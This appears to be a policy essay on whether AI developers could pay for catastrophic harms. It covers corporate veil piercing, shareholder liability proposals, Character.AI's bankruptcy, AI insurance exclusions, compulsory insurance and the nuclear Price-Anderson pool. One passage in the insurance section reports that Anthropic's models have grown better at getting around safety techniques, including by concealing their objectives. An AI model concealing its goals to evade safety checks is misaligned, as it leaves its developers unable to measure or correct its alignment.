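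Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined about 1,600 American decisions. Courts held shareholders liable for their company's debts in about 40% of them, but never the shareholders of a publicly traded company. They did so less often for people with tort claims (31%) than for people who had a contract with the company (42%), even though people with contracts could have protected themselves by asking for a guarantee. The 40% figure overstates a typical claimant's chances, because people with hopeless cases mostly settle or never sue.

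Victims of an AI catastrophe would probably have less success holding investors liable than Thompson's average claimant. A company with $131 billion in the bank is not an empty shell, and its outside investors have little role in running it. According to the filing, Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so they have little control over how careful the company is, and a court would have little reason to hold them responsible.

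### Becoming judgment-proof on purpose

LoPucki (1996), in *The Death of Liability*, argued that these protections would eventually make lawsuits useless. A company could borrow against everything it owned, lease its equipment from a separate company, put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets or move its wealth abroad. LoPucki expected the practice to spread because computers were making such arrangements cheaper to manage and companies that avoided liability would have lower costs than competitors that did not. White (1998), in *Corporate Judgment Proofing*, looked for this trend in the accounts of American companies and did not find it.

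Anthropic's accounts mostly support White. The company has $131 billion in cash, which is the easiest asset for a court to seize. A company that wanted to keep its wealth away from victims would not hold so much of it. The leased chips fit LoPucki's description better, but they are worth much less than the cash.

Courts also resist some of the cruder methods. Johnson & Johnson faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it put the claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court threw out the bankruptcy case in January 2023, reasoning that the subsidiary was not in financial distress because Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund it with up to about $61.5 billion. Under that reasoning, a subsidiary with less funding from its parent might have been allowed to stay in bankruptcy.

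Companies can shield their assets from victims by borrowing against them, because secured lenders are paid first. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) recommend limiting this priority, so that lenders come first up to a fixed amount of debt and victims come before any debt above it. In their model, an entrepreneur borrows for a business that might injure bystanders. Secured lenders charge less interest because they know they will be repaid even after an accident, so the owner keeps more of the profit when nothing goes wrong and has more reason to prevent an accident. But secured debt also shifts losses onto victims, which leads the owner to borrow too much of it and take too little care. Paying victims before all lenders stops the excessive borrowing but makes every loan more expensive, which again weakens the owner's incentive to prevent accidents.

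This reform would make only a modest difference for today's leading AI developers. If Anthropic owned the leased chips outright and they kept their full value after a disaster, victims could claim another $36 billion. That would cover 18% of the losses from a $200 billion disaster, but only about 0.3% of the losses from a $13.7 trillion one.

### Making shareholders pay

Changing what shareholders owe could bring in much more. Easterbrook and Fischel set out a well-known defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). If shareholders owed a company's debts, each would have to watch the managers closely. They would also have to watch one another, because creditors would pursue the richest first, and the others might sell their shares to people with no money. Nobody could safely own small stakes in hundreds of companies, since any one of them could ruin the investor.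 A share would also be worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, which would make it hard for a stock market to set a single price.

Hansmann and Kraakman answered this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). They pointed out that most of these problems arise only if one shareholder can be made to pay the whole debt. They proposed that shareholders should owe a company's unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall. An investor's share of the debt would then not depend on how rich the other shareholders were. They kept limited liability for debts to banks and suppliers, who, unlike strangers the company injures, can charge more for the risk or refuse to deal with the company.

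If a developer with $130 billion in assets caused a $2 trillion disaster, the shortfall would be $1.87 trillion. Under the proposal, a saver whose shares were worth $10,000 before the disaster, when the developer was valued at $965 billion, would lose the $10,000 and owe about $19,400 more. Many people could pay that, though it would be painful. A technology company with a 10% stake would owe $187 billion. If the disaster cost $20 trillion instead, the same saver would owe about $206,000, and many shareholders would go bankrupt. The proposal would therefore raise the amount of harm that somebody could pay for, perhaps several times over, but some harms would still be too large.

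The prospect of a bill of this kind would give developers a reason to take care long before a disaster. Investors who feared it would pay less for shares in a developer that seemed reckless, so managers who own shares would have a reason to be careful. This works only if investors can tell a reckless developer from a careful one, and it is unclear that they can.

Shareholders would also try to sell before they became liable. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore proposed holding liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or, if this came earlier, when managers realised that claims were very likely. It would be harder to deal with shares moving to owners whom American courts can't reach. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that financial markets would make such moves easy. Foreign or thinly funded investors could hold the shares, and richer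 ones could buy contracts that paid the same profits without making them shareholders. Anthropic's ownership already has many layers. Cape Fear Advisors mentions a fund that has $134 million of exposure to Anthropic, about 18% of the fund's assets, through a separate company. A proportional rule would have to reach through that company and perhaps through the fund to its own investors. A rule based on economic holdings would also attach no liability to the founders' Class F share, even though it carries a majority of the votes.

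History gives some support to the idea that stock markets could cope with shareholder liability. California made shareholders liable for their proportion of company debts until 1931, and Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no sign that share prices rose when the state ended this rule. Either the rule had cost shareholders little or they had found ways around it. In the early twentieth century, some American states made shareholders of failed banks pay in extra money. Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks under stricter versions of these rules held fewer risky assets. This is some of the most direct evidence that owners' liability changes how much risk a company takes, though the extra payment was capped and benefited depositors rather than injured strangers.

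### Character.AI's creditors

Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 shows how these rules affect claimants in a much smaller case. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched the chatbot company in 2021. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

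*A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Google paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal with Character.AI. Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both of its founders. Press reports at the time said that most of the money went to buy out Character.AI's investors. That autumn, Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families followed. A fraction of the $2.7 billion could have settled a great many such claims, but by then most of the money had left the company.

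There is no public evidence that anyone arranged the deal to avoid the families' claims. Bankruptcy law sometimes allows the recovery of money a company gave away before it failed, if the company received too little in return and was already short of funds. The federal time limit is two years, and the Google deal was slightly older than that when Character.AI filed. State laws often allow four years, but another rule protects many payments for shares, so creditors would have a difficult case.

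Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reported that Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's. Google, which the families had also sued, settled as well. The amounts are secret. If the families received their money promptly, the bankruptcy should hardly affect them. People who had not settled by October are in a much weaker position, and the company still faces private lawsuits and state investigations, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

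Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction on 1 December. The company was formed one day before it made an opening bid of $10 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Its final bid was just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain of Character.AI's legal claims. The two bids add up to about 5% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation.

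That leaves at most about $45 million in cash against debts of more than $50 million, before any new damages. The lawyers and bankers who run the bankruptcy and any secured lenders get paid first. Injured people come after them, alongside suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and will probably get only part of what a court might have awarded them. Nobody can say how much until the claims are in.

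They will also be unable to make claims against the business itself. Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", in the words of the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The chatbots would continue under a new owner, and people with old claims would have a right only to the sale money. This helps creditors in one way, because a buyer who had to take on the lawsuits would have offered less or not bid at all. But anyone the chatbots harm in future may have to sue a company with even less money than Character.AI, since a newly formed company need not own much besides the app.

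The sale still needs the court's approval, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general oppose it, mainly because of what might happen to users' private conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's contract did not extend the privacy promises beyond the sale's completion. The company says that accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. Nguyen (2026) announced in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* that, within two days of the bankruptcy filing, Oregon and other states had asked for protections for children.

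When a company has too little money to pay damages, plaintiffs can also sue the people who ran it. In the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint*, the state's attorney general names Shazeer and de Freitas as defendants alongside the company. The court would not have to pierce the corporate veil to hold them liable, because limited liability does not protect shareholders from liability for wrongs they committed themselves. Kentucky would have to prove what each founder personally did. If it succeeded, it could collect from two wealthy men, but even founders' fortunes are small beside the larger harms in the table.

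After the lawsuits began, Character.AI added messages that directed users to mental health services, and in late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes came too late for the families who had sued, but the threat of damages may have influenced a company that was losing money every month and could not have paid many large awards. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, because senators and regulators were pressing the company at the same time and bad publicity was driving people away.

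### How Anthropic describes catastrophe to investors

Character.AI's case concerned harm to individual users. Anthropic's founders feared much worse, but Mowshowitz finds little in the company's filing about what a catastrophe would do to it. The filing mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could lead to human extinction or something comparable, only briefly and in the passive voice. It presents alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, mostly as an ordinary business difficulty. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to give up money for safety. Mowshowitz has written about extinction risk for years and may expect more than a prospectus normally contains.

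The brevity is still informative, because American law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue if the registration document leaves out something important, and companies therefore tend to include too many warnings. But those warnings concern losses to investors. Human extinction would destroy every other investment too, so it gives an investor no reason to prefer a different share, much as the shared loss drops out of the calculation in Tan's model of a race. A catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic but left the rest of the economy standing would matter far more to someone choosing between shares.

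Anthropic tells investors that profit is not its only aim. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty might make its directors more careful than Shavell's model would predict. But victims cannot enforce it, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests.

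### Is nearly a trillion dollars enough to lose?

Anthropic's investors would lose $965 billion if a catastrophe destroyed the company. For many harms, that potential loss is reason enough to be careful, so the judgment-proof argument doesn't apply to them. A disaster on the scale of Katrina would cost about an eighth of that sum, and a company that expected to pay for it would have a strong financial reason to prevent it. The earlier model also suggested that an owner with this much at stake would take most of the worthwhile care against a $2 trillion harm.

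The reply is weaker when taking care means delaying release. Suppose, to use invented percentages, that three months of extra testing would remove a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, but would cost Anthropic 2% of its value by letting rivals get ahead. The delay would cost the owners $19.3 billion and save them 1% of the company's $965 billion value, or about $9.7 billion, so they would rather release the system. For the world as a whole, the delay would be worth $137 billion, about seven times what it costs the owners. Anthropic appears to regard falling behind as very expensive. By Mowshowitz's account, the company says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry.

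A high valuation can also disappear without an accident. Character.AI lost about 95% of its value in three and a half years, mostly because it cost too much to run. If its managers had been careful only because they had a billion dollars to lose, they would have had less and less reason to be careful as the money ran out. Anthropic is far stronger, but its $800 billion of commitments would make any fall in demand dangerous, and its owners might then prefer a gamble that could save the company.

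It also matters who would lose the $965 billion. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in Anthropic shares has a strong reason to avoid a collapse, while an early investor who sells in the public offering has much less reason. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company would lose little if Anthropic collapsed, but it would suffer if a catastrophe damaged all its other holdings, so it ought to want more care than the founders do. It would have very little say, however, because the founders' single share outvotes everyone else on most questions.

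Alphabet supports the reply best. If the same three-month delay cost it $19.3 billion but removed a 1% chance of losing its $3,800 billion value, its owners would choose to wait, because removing that risk would be worth $38 billion to them. This assumes that a disaster would bring down the entire group. If Alphabet could let an AI subsidiary fail and keep its advertising business, it would have far less to lose and might not wait.

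## Insurance records: how much AI liability insurers will carry

A developer's insurance adds to what its victims can collect. In October 2025 OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's (2025) summary of a *Financial Times* story, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. A $300 million policy could pay for one verdict like Tesla's, but it is only about a fifth of the cover PG&E had for the Camp Fire. OpenAI's cover was at most half a percent of the $60 billion it had raised from investors, a total reported in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

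OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. This form of self-insurance would ensure that some cash was available to pay victims, but it would not add to the company's wealth, and no outside insurer would charge the company more for being careless.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries, and a federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, Claims Journal, 2026). Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company could easily pay the rest, since $1.5 billion is about 1% of its cash. The settlement is a poor guide to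 how insurers would treat an accident, because they often refuse to cover a policyholder's intentional acts.

In the same filing, Anthropic warns more broadly that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It says that individual insurers, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might not have enough capacity after a catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The insurance industry's finances suggest that the warning about capacity is more than the usual legal caution.

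### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Businesses that use AI may be losing cover too. Most hold a general liability policy, which pays if the business injures people or damages their property. Many of these policies do not mention AI, and an insurer may have to pay for harm involving AI because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies were still silent in September 2026, which could lead to disputes over claims.

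Silent cover may compensate victims, but it does little to make anyone careful. Evan Greenberg, chief executive of the insurer Chubb, said in October 2026 that AI liability was "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). If insurers did not consider AI when they set premiums, careful and careless users of AI pay the same, as the owners of good and bad fuel tanks did under Michigan's old state fund.

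Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offers three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

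Insurers generally have to file changes in coverage with state regulators. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The first exclusions took effect in January 2026. S&P Global reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had also applied to limit what they would pay for AI claims.

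It is unclear how many policies now contain an exclusion, because an insurer with permission to use one may decide not to. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the standard wording, did not know how many insurers were adopting it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expected rapid adoption, but that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium because exclusions make a policy less attractive. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers are narrowing cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies separately, so a claim may not be covered by any of them.

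Exclusions in customers' policies could increase what developers owe. A hospital whose insurer will not pay for a chatbot's bad advice has more reason to sue the developer, or to demand an indemnity before signing a contract. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. AI companies mostly give indemnities for copyright claims, so these may not cover injuries, but each one adds to the claims a developer might have to pay from the same funds.

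Specialist insurers, including Testudo, are offering to fill part of the gap. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, has advertised limits of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has advertised up to $50 million. Limits of this size suit a business whose chatbot leaks customers' data or gives them false information, but they would not noticeably increase what a leading developer could pay after a catastrophe.

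### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a loss is. Cover of $10 billion should cost about $10 million a year if the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and about $100 million if it is 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which figure is right, because the chance of such a decade is 99% at the lower risk and still 90% at the higher one. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and developers replace their models every few months.

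Insurers sometimes cover things that have rarely gone wrong, such as nuclear plants, by studying how they might fail. This is harder with AI, because even developers have difficulty telling how safe a model is. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company says its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result".

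AI losses could also hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, about ten customers will claim in an average year, for a total of $100 million, and $200 million will be enough to pay everyone in more than 99.8% of years. But suppose all the customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing for all of them together. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs $10 billion to pay every claim if the model fails.

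That reserve is expensive. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, a fair premium is about $110,000 per policy when losses are independent and $600,000 when they happen together. Many customers would not pay six times their expected loss. An insurer that charged less would be relying on the bad year never coming. Insurers that had covered financial instruments lost heavily in the 2008 crisis, and some needed a bailout, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

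The largest AI harms would exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, had about $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $760 billion worldwide in September 2025, according to the broker Aon. Nearly all of this money already backs policies on homes, cars and businesses, and no insurer would risk more than a small part of its capital on one customer. Trout's estimate of what commercial insurers could offer a developer, about $20 billion, is therefore far below the industry's total capital.

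The table compares these amounts with the cost of Hurricane Katrina ($125 billion) and of a million deaths ($13.7 trillion).

| Source of money | $ billion | Share of a Katrina | Share of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy mentioned above | 0.05 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| OpenAI's reported cover (at most) | 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Trout's estimate of the commercial limit | 20 | 16% | 0.15% |
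| All capital of US property and casualty insurers | 1,100 | 880% | 8% |

Trout's limit on what insurers could provide is thus about 70 times the coverage OpenAI reportedly had. Part of today's shortage may disappear as insurers learn about AI and developers become willing to pay for coverage. But coverage would still fall short for a disaster that killed a million people, even if every American insurer put in everything it had.

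### What compulsory insurance would change

An insurance mandate is meant to make a company pay now for harm that it could not pay for later. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but this person's expected loss is only $1,000, because they can lose no more than the $100,000 they have. If the law requires $500,000 of insurance, the premium is $5,000. The person must pay it whether or not there is an accident, so they have to consider much more of the risk when deciding whether to go ahead.

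The premium can also reward care. Without insurance, lowering the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9% would save this person $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover, the same reduction would also take $500 off the premium if the insurer could see the improvement.

As in Shavell's 1986 model, cover usually makes customers less careful if the insurer cannot observe their care. Someone with $100,000 in assets and $950,000 of cover would pay only the last $50,000 of a $1 million loss, instead of losing the full $100,000. The premium also weakens their incentive to take care, since money already spent on it is no longer at risk in an accident.

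Shavell compares this with a minimum asset requirement, which bars anyone who owns less than a stated amount. It keeps out the people with the least to lose without making the others less careful, but it also keeps out some poor people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell finds that some requirement is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care. In the earlier illustration of an AI release with a 2% chance of causing $2,000 billion of harm, that means an average gain below $40 billion.

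Insurance requirements are better when insurers can observe how much care a developer takes, and asset requirements may be better otherwise. The law should not automatically set either requirement high enough to cover the full harm, because a start-up might have a product worth far more than the risk it creates but be unable to pay a large premium until the product earns money.

Most of the laws Shavell examined let a company count its own assets towards the required amount. Under such a rule, a $20 billion mandate would not make Anthropic buy any insurance, because its cash far exceeds that amount. The mandate would mainly affect smaller companies. An uninsured start-up with $1 billion that planned the same release and spent nothing on safety would expect to pay about $20 million in damages. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $400 million. Some start-ups would give up, as many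 small Texas drillers did when they had to buy bonds, but the premium would still be only 1% of the $40 billion of expected harm.

Suppose instead that the law made every developer buy $20 billion of cover, however rich it was. If the insurer could observe the firm's care perfectly, the firm with $130 billion in the earlier illustration would have about $150 billion at stake when deciding how careful to be. It would lower the chance of catastrophe from 1.5% to 1.3%, still well above the efficient level of 0.1%. If the insurer could not observe the firm's care at all, the chance would stay at about 1.5%. The insurance would hardly weaken the firm's incentive, because a $2,000 billion disaster would still take everything the firm owned.

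Cover of this kind would do more damage where liability already deters carelessness. In an accident costing $20 billion, the uninsured firm would risk the full $20 billion. With a policy that paid the whole loss and a premium that didn't depend on how careful the firm was, it would risk only its reputation and its future premiums. A badly designed mandate could therefore make developers less careful about harms they could have paid for, while barely changing how careful they are about larger ones. Making the firm pay the first part of any loss would limit the problem.

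Insurance is even less useful against harms that no court would survive to judge. Nobody would be left to claim on a policy against human extinction, so an insurer could sell one without expecting to pay. Competition would push the policy's price towards zero, however likely extinction was.

### Trout's conditions

All this assumes that insurers influence their customers only through the price. Trout points out that they can also inspect a customer, insist on particular precautions, refuse to insure it, pay for safety research, or lobby for stricter laws. Refusal is especially important when the developer is judgment-proof. If the law forbids a company to operate without insurance, an insurer can stop a dangerous release by refusing coverage, even though the company could never have paid for the damage.

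Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers use these powers well. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes and spread good practices, while sceptics cite insurers that underpriced cover to win customers or accepted superficial compliance from policyholders. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages, and that this depends on the policyholder, the risk covered, the type of insurer and the market.

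Trout finds that the best arrangement for the leading AI developers would be a single specialised insurer covering a few large companies against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so have a reason to want them to be careful. A single insurer would also have no competitors offering easier terms.

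Trout would support this with a narrow mandate for a large amount of cover, and would not let developers meet it with a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. A captive only moves money within the company, so nobody outside has a reason to check how careful the company is. Trout also thinks insurance would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault, or made them the only party liable. The insurer would then find it harder to avoid paying by blaming somebody else, and would have more reason to prevent the accident.

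Trout concludes that such an arrangement could do a lot of good but is "unlikely to happen by default". Developments since then support that prediction. Large insurers have been excluding AI, and the specialist policies on sale cover fairly routine failures for tens of millions of dollars, which is close to the reverse of what Trout recommends. A law that only required every AI company to hold a small general policy would expand this market without addressing catastrophic risk, and Trout calls a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate the worse option.

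The first half is harder to judge. A mutual would have to rely mostly on its members' money. If five developers each paid in $2 billion a year, it would take more than 12 years to collect enough for one Katrina-sized disaster and about 1,400 years for a million deaths. Nearly all of the mutual's value would therefore have to come from inspecting developers and refusing cover. But a mutual owned by developers might be reluctant to stop one of them from releasing a profitable model. Members would also have to show their unreleased systems to an organisation partly owned by their rivals.

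The mutual's staff would still need tests that reliably separate safe models from dangerous ones, and a regulator with the same tests could refuse a licence just as well. An insurer has an advantage over a regulator because its own money is at stake. That advantage shrinks as the possible harm grows beyond what the insurer could pay, because an insurer with $20 billion is as judgment-proof against a $2 trillion disaster as a developer with $20 billion. Trout's proposal therefore looks strongest for harms of tens of billions of dollars, which many start-ups could not pay for but a well-funded mutual could.

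### Insurance to encourage adoption

Another concern about the exclusions is that businesses may hold back from using AI if they cannot insure it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Allen proposes four policy interventions to build a strong American market for AI insurance, which he says would act as "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption.

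A better insurance market would help with harms small enough to be compensated. A bank that can insure its AI system against expensive mistakes is more likely to use it, and its customers are more likely to get compensation. Insurers would also see many small failures and could learn which precautions prevent them. Greenberg expects certification standards for AI use to develop for this purpose, and the OECD article says insurers should require good risk management before they offer full cover, as cyber insurers often do.

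Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause are already too eager to go ahead, so by the judgment-proof argument, insurance should slow them down. Insurance that made AI cheaper to adopt without charging for catastrophic risk would increase use of the same few models, so a single failure in one of them would reach more people. Even in a well-functioning market, private insurers could not pay for the largest of these failures unless a government promised to cover the losses they could not.

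## Proposed schemes: industry pools and government indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, covers nuclear accidents too large for private insurers. It makes the whole industry share the cost of an accident and limits what the industry must pay. Recent proposals for AI borrow heavily from it.

### How the nuclear pool works

The operator of a large reactor must buy as much private liability insurance as it can get, currently $500 million for each plant site. If an accident causes more harm to the public than that insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, however careful it has been. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in this pool, so the contributions could reach $15.0 billion. With a possible 5% surcharge and the operator's own insurance,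 the industry's total liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion.

After a severe release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, because operators must waive most of their legal defences. Victims may also sue a supplier, but *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (2008) explains that the operator's cover pays for the supplier's liability, so all the claims draw on the same money.

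If that money runs out, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the extra money would come from. Unless Congress acts, victims bear the rest of the loss. Their own insurance would not help, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, but there is no AI pool to cover the excluded losses.

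Even the money below the limit would arrive slowly. Operators pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full pool, at about $2.3 billion a year, would take more than six years. Earth Track, a critic of the scheme, points out that the delay makes the payments worth less and that the pool shrinks as reactors close.

The government used to bear most of the risk. In 1957 each operator had to carry $60 million of insurance, and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress decided the industry had grown enough to take over, and by 1982 the operators' contributions had replaced the federal money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, has since reported that the government's obligations have in effect ended for large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay into the pool, and the government still backs them, up to a total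 of $560 million.

No accident has yet required contributions from the pool. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. So the scheme has compensated victims quickly when one site's insurance was enough, but it has not been tested by a larger harm. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for an American accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, at $47.8 billion, and reports that the damage to the public in Japan exceeded $90 billion.

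### Does the cap make operators careless?

A cap reduces what an operator can lose, so in Shavell's model it should also reduce how much care the operator takes. The economist Anthony Heyes argues in *Regulation* (2002) that the cap is a subsidy even if no serious accident happens, because it saves operators the price of full insurance every year. Likewise, if the government paid for a driver's car insurance, the driver would gain even without a crash.

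The size of the subsidy is much harder to establish. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that this was four to ten times too high because of a mistake about the insurance contracts. Heyes later warned against trusting either figure, because both studies inferred the risk of a catastrophe from the premiums insurers charged for smaller losses. That method assumes insurers know the risk, and Heyes doubts that anybody does. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, instead used engineers' estimates of accident risk and concluded that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

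In *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (The Hill, 2016), Benjamin Zycher of the American Enterprise Institute denies that the cap is a subsidy. He argues that potential victims can also reduce the harm by living and building elsewhere, and that too many of them would settle near reactors if they expected full compensation. This argument has some force for a power station, whose location is known, but very little for an AI system that could harm people wherever they are.

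No study has measured how much the cap affects the care operators take. Operators have another strong reason to prevent a meltdown: it would destroy their own plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost an estimated $1 billion, about 14 times what the insurers paid out to the public. An AI developer might lose its customers after a catastrophe, but its data centres and model could survive undamaged. A similar cap might therefore reduce care more among AI developers than it has among nuclear operators. Nuclear operators also answer to a regulator that can close their plants, and Heyes notes that the cap leaves that regulator to do more of the work of preventing accidents.

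Another complaint, which Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) makes, is that pooling gives no operator any reason to consider what its own risks cost. That goes too far, because an operator with a bad safety record pays more for its private insurance. But the contributions to the pool are equal for every reactor, and Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, found that equal contributions do little for safety. They modelled how long a utility would wait before installing safety equipment that regulators had ordered without setting a deadline:

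| Contribution after an accident | Wait before installing |
|---|---|
| $5 million, equal for all | 3.81 years |
| $65 million, equal for all | 3.58 years |
| $65 million, with 30% off for plants that have installed it | 1.65 years |

In a model with assumed costs and accident risks, making the equal contribution 13 times larger brought the installation forward by less than three months, while a discount for safer plants brought it forward by almost two years. The larger contribution had little effect because a utility that must pay the same amount whichever reactor fails can do little to avoid the bill when others own most of the reactors.

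Fear of liability can still affect nuclear projects before construction begins. In July 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japan to help fund small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama stalled because Japanese lenders worried that they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to a *Financial Times* story reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had promised the lenders that they would not have to pay, but only verbally. The lenders' caution might delay the reactors but would not necessarily make them safer.

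### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout's 2024 paper, proposes a similar regime for Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The model's developer would be strictly liable for the harm, and nobody else would be liable. Victims would know whom to sue, and an insurer would not risk paying for the same accident through several companies' policies.

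The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it. Trout points out that every company's liability is already capped in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A legal cap set well above a start-up's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would make the start-up pay premiums for harm it could not cover itself, and its victims would receive more of the compensation they are owed.

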